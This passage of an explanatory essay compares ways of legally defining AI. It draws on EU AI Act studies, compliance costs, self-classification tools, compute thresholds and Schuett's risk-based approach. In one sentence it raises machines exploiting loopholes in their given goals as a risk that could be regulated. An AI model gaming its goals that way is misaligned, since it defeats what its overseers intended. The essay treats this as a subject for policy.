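According to the European Commission, the vast majority of systems that meet the definition will face no requirements under the AI Act. The Act's layout supports this. *The AI Act Primarily Regulates High-Risk AI Systems*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, counts 30 of the 112 articles as covering high-risk systems and only four as setting rules common to all AI systems. Most of the rest are administrative.

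Some lawyers think the definition matters little. Conventus Law's *EU*, a commentary by lawyers at Linklaters, grants that the definition is opaque but argues that the regulated uses usually need technology sophisticated enough to be obviously AI. Outside those uses, it calls the question "largely academic". The main exception is the credit scorecard, which is regulated but needs no sophisticated technology. Data Protection Report, by contrast, says the definition "really matters", because breaking the Act's bans can bring large fines.

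appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* tests a related estimate. In 2021 the Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. The institute collected public descriptions of 628 German AI start-ups and their 2,451 uses of AI, had a language model classify each use, and had legal experts review the results. It then gave each start-up the category of its riskiest use. It could not classify 69 of them. Of the other 559, 142 (25.4%) had a high-risk use, 147 (26.3%) had only transparency duties and 270 (48.3%) had neither.

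The institute concludes that the Commission's estimate doesn't hold for German AI start-ups, but the Commission estimated a share of applications, while the institute counted companies, which had about four uses each. If 7% of uses were high-risk and were spread randomly across companies, about a quarter of companies with four uses would have at least one (1 − 0.93^4 ≈ 0.25). Uses within one company tend to be alike, so the real share of high-risk uses is probably higher than 7%, but these figures don't show that it exceeds 15%.

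The study fits less well with the "vast majority" statement, because 59% of the 111 generative AI start-ups had transparency duties and 12% had high-risk ones. However, these companies all sell AI, and spam filters and keyboards may well make up most of the AI systems in use.

An earlier study, appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), found more uncertainty. Of more than 100 company systems assessed under the draft Act, it classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%.

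Misclassifying a product near the boundary can be expensive. The institute cites a 2021 estimate, made for the Commission, that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year on compliance for one product. Raposo (2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*) also thinks the Act regulates too much, and calls the 2026 amendments "more cosmetic than real". But she objects especially to the demands on high-risk systems, and a narrower definition would ease those only for the products it no longer covered.

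### One duty for every AI system

The Commission's statement leaves out AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. Since February 2025, Article 4 has placed an AI literacy duty on everyone who provides an AI system or uses one at work, however risky the system is.

The original article required these organisations to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. In the Digital Omnibus of 2026, the European Union replaced this with a duty to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, without having to guarantee any particular level for any individual. The stated reason is that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. The Commission had proposed lifting the duty from companies altogether, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' briefing *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

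A dental practice with a machine-learned spam filter therefore has a duty under the AI Act. The burden should be tiny. The measures can take account of what the staff know and how they use the system, so a few sentences of advice might be enough. But Paul, Weiss advises businesses to document their measures, keep training records and connect the training to the AI systems they use. A company that follows this advice needs a list of its AI systems, and it must apply the definition to all its software to write one.

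The Omnibus also gave companies a reason to want their software to count as AI. A new Article 4a lets providers and users of any AI system process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems had this permission. A bank that relies on paragraph 42 of the Commission's guidelines to say that its scorecard isn't AI can't use the permission to check whether the scorecard treats a minority unfairly.

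### The cost of finding out

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied people who had to classify their own systems. They built a web tool that leads users through the Act's tests one question at a time and tried it on 78 employees of a global company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven of them each classified a real project while researchers watched, and the other 67 worked alone in a second round.

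People in the first round often struggled to tell whether the definition of an AI system applied to their project. In a follow-up questionnaire, only half said they felt confident using the tool without help. In the second round, 21 of the 67 people had trouble with particular questions. Nine of those 21 mentioned the question about EU product safety law, so the definition was not the only obstacle and perhaps not the largest.

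The researchers saw several misclassifications but did not measure how common they were. Some people chose a banned practice because they imagined someone misusing their system, although the question concerned its intended use.

The participants brought projects they already thought of as AI, so the study offers little evidence about a company that has never thought of its scorecard or forecasting tool that way. The researchers also collected their data before the Commission published its guidelines. They think the guidelines helped by confirming that machine learning counts, but object that the Commission doesn't define "limited capacity", the phrase it uses to exclude some simple systems. Reed Smith, another law firm, says in *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* that the guidelines lack the practical "grip" a company needs to assess its position with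 legal certainty.

Even a careful paraphrase can change which systems a definition covers. The tool's question was whether a system "makes decisions with some autonomy", but under Article 3(1) a prediction or recommendation is enough. Someone classifying the caseworker's risk score could honestly answer no, because the caseworker makes the decisions, and would wrongly conclude that the Act doesn't apply.

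### Staying outside on purpose

If a legal definition of AI depends on technique, companies have a reason to choose a technique it leaves out. Judging by Poretschkin and Naeven's two credit scorecards, a bank would lose almost nothing by doing this.

Companies should not be able to avoid the rules just by changing a label. Paul, Weiss reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, calling a component a "performance optimiser" makes no difference if its failure could physically endanger someone.

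Those guidelines, however, cover the high-risk category, not the definition. A provider who claims that a listed system is not high-risk must document the reasoning and register the system in an EU database, but a provider who decides that its product isn't AI has no such duties under the Act. Authorities will find it harder to notice companies that exclude themselves this way, and nobody can easily count them.

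### What a good definition needs

Schuett derives his criteria for a legal definition partly from higher law. The EU's principle of proportionality forbids measures that go further than their aims require, so a definition must not be over-inclusive. Laws should also be effective, so a definition must not be under-inclusive either. The EU's principle of legal certainty requires that people be able to know their obligations, and the US vagueness doctrine prohibits laws whose meaning ordinary people have to guess. A definition should therefore be precise and understandable. Schuett treats practicability and flexibility as good legislative practice. A definition is practicable if officials and companies can apply it with little effort, using information they normally have.

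He applied these criteria to existing definitions of AI, and then to three narrower ways of describing a product: how its developers made it, what people use it for, and what it can do.

| Does it meet the criterion? | Definitions of AI | Technique | Use | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
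| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

European lawyers still disagree about whether a regression counts as machine learning under the Act, so Schuett seems too optimistic in thinking it is easy to determine whether a system uses a particular technique.

### Six approaches and the test systems

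All five test systems can do serious harm, so there is a case for some law to cover each of them, but not the program that sends invoice reminders. The table shows what each of the main approaches would cover, assuming that the protein-design model is a working product and that a computer learned the caseworker's risk score from past files.

| Approach | Chatbot | Protein-design model | Credit scorecard | Benefits rule | Caseworker's risk score | Invoice program |
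|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad functional definition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only systems that learn | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the learning must be complex | No | Yes | No |
| List of techniques, as in the EU's 2021 proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguably | Yes | Arguably |
| Threshold of 10^26 operations | Its model, if large enough | No | No | No | No | No |
| A definition for each purpose | Yes | If a law defines such tools | Yes | If the wording includes hand-written rules | Yes | No |
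| No definition of AI, only rules on particular risks | If a rule deals with chatbots | If a rule deals with biological risks | Yes, under a rule on decisions about people | Yes, under the same rule | Yes, under the same rule | No |

### Broad or narrow

O'Shaughnessy starts with a broad definition because people easily miss the harm that simple algorithms do when the arithmetic looks objective. But a definition that covers nearly all software hardly distinguishes anything. The duties then depend on the list of regulated uses, and a legislature could apply that list to "software" and avoid the argument over how to define AI.

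A supporter of the broad definition can accept this, because a definition with little legal effect would also do little harm as long as no duty applied to everything it covered. The EU's AI literacy duty does apply to everything the definition covers, but that is a better reason to drop the duty than to narrow the definition.

A narrow definition would cover only systems that learn. Estonia wanted something close to this in 2021, and Conventus Law's commentary suggests that the Commission could have presumed, for the time being, that only certain technologies such as machine learning are AI. Such a definition would be easier to apply than a test of whether software reasons. It would also reflect a real difference, as O'Shaughnessy acknowledges that complex learned systems can fail unexpectedly in situations their training data did not include, and that often nobody can explain their outputs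 simply.

The drawback is that a narrow definition excludes hand-written rules like Robodebt's. Supporters of a narrow definition can reply that such rules need a separate statute on automated public decisions, but that answer depends on the legislature passing one.

A narrow definition meant to leave out the credit scorecard also has to specify how complex the learning must be.

Sun and colleagues describe a proposal by Tomić and Štimac to add to the EU's wording three features that any AI system should have: decision models, data and an interface. An inspector could check for these more easily than for a capability to infer. But the invoice program has data and an interface, and its 30-day rule is arguably a decision model, so the test would exclude the program only if the law defined "decision model" narrowly.

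### Lists and thresholds

The European Commission's 2021 annex of techniques is the best evidence on lists that a regulator updates, though legislators dropped it before anyone could update it. A shorter list might have survived if governments objected mainly to the annex's breadth. But Denmark also objected to letting the Commission change the scope of the whole Act, and that objection would apply to a list of any length.

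Legislators still use such lists for other purposes. Article 7 of the Act lets the Commission amend the list of high-risk uses, within limits. In 2026 the European Union also gave the Commission power to add or withdraw types of AI system in a new Annex XIV as technology develops. That annex includes AI technologies, but it only describes what the bodies that certify high-risk systems are competent to assess. A regulator's list seems easier to accept when it doesn't decide which products the whole law covers.

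A list of examples may be more useful than a list of techniques. Schnitzer and colleagues found that people consulted worked examples more than any other help in the tool, while links to the legal text helped least. They recommend an official catalogue of classified systems that gives the reasons for each step of the classification. A catalogue would make the definition easier to apply, though a new product might resemble none of the entries and a court could disagree with them.

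A threshold lets a law set its scope by a number instead of by deciding what counts as AI. California's SB 53 uses a threshold for training compute. Miranda Bogen recounts in the handbook by Cavello and colleagues that the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the company Anthropic supported the law. OpenAI and some industry groups opposed its obligations. Some critics questioned the threshold, but less loudly than in earlier disputes, and Bogen thinks one likely reason is that the law provides for regular reviews.

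A developer can work out its duties in advance from the amount of compute used in training, but no review can make that amount a good indicator of danger, as protein-design models show.

Measuring capability directly would come closer to what legislators worry about. Sun and colleagues summarise a framework by Burden and others that identifies general-purpose models through four groups of abilities:

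- attention and search;
- comprehension and compositional expression;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

Developers would learn the result only after paying for the training, and someone would have to keep the tests up to date. The protein-design model might also do badly on most of these abilities, since they involve general thinking rather than skill with molecules.

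### A definition for each purpose

The handbook's introduction, by the lawyer Nicholas Garcia, assumes that no single definition of AI is correct. It sorts nearly all existing legal definitions into four families, derived from the US defence definition of 2018, the OECD's wording, the term "automated decision system" and the EU's "general-purpose AI".

Garcia advises drafters to choose deliberately. Drafters often copy a definition without the neighbouring terms that limited it, and a change of a few words can then alter who has duties. The moratorium on state AI laws that the House passed in 2025 reused broad wording for a very different purpose.

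Separate legal definitions could confuse people, and there is some evidence for this worry. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that "safety component" meant one thing in the AI Act and another in the EU's machinery rules, so someone who knew one law could misread the other without noticing. Separate definitions are less likely to cause confusion if they also have separate names. Few people would mistake an automated decision system for a frontier model, but they are more likely to confuse two laws' different definitions of "AI system".

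None of the four families fits the protein-design model well, so legislators would have to write a separate definition for such tools.

### No definition of AI

Schuett would keep the term AI out of a law's scope. He would have legislators start from a risk and regulate what causes it. If they worry that machines will exploit loopholes in the goals they are given, they could regulate reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by pursuing rewards. For police surveillance, they could regulate facial recognition, and for unfair refusals, decisions that a machine makes without human involvement.

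Garcia closes the handbook by Cavello and colleagues with a similar argument. Discrimination, unsafe products and deception all existed before AI, and AI often makes them larger or harder to see but seldom creates them. Laws that describe a technology also go out of date. Early US telecommunications law was written for voice calls over dedicated circuits, so officials struggled to classify data networks. Even O'Shaughnessy, who prefers a broad definition, accepts that legislators can do without a definition when precision isn't essential, and cites a UNESCO document that focuses on AI's effects.

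Schuett argues that "AI" is an extreme case of vagueness, even if courts manage with many other vague legal terms, and that leaving the definition to judges only passes them the problem. The EU's experience supports him so far, since the Court of Justice has not yet interpreted the AI Act's definition.

Schuett thought the EU's 2021 proposal already came close to his approach. He called its definition of AI an "empty shell", because the real content was in the lists of techniques and high-risk uses. That description fits the final Act less well, because the Act dropped the list of techniques, and cases the list would have settled now depend on how the word "infers" is interpreted.

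His own drafting has problems too. He recommends combining several elements, and his example is a law on facial recognition systems for law enforcement "based on supervised learning", meaning training on labelled examples. Each extra condition makes a law more precise but excludes more systems, and under-inclusiveness is the one criterion that all three of his narrower descriptions already fail. A police force could avoid the law by buying a system trained on unlabelled images, a method that the Commission's guidelines describe for image recognition. The law would work better without the words "based on supervised learning".

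To write rules on particular risks, legislators must also foresee those risks. That is manageable for decisions about people, as Canada's directive shows, but harder for very general systems, which have no particular use to name. Schuett concedes this about a future AI that matches people at most mental tasks, and suggests regulating abilities that could lead to one, such as "recursive self-improvement". He defines that as an agent's ability "to iteratively improve its own performance". Read literally, this definition might include a voice recogniser that adjusts to its owner.

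Garcia's point that AI seldom creates new harms is also weakest for the largest models. A rule that covers only known uses can't protect people from an ability nobody has used yet, so for these models legislators probably do need to describe the technology itself.
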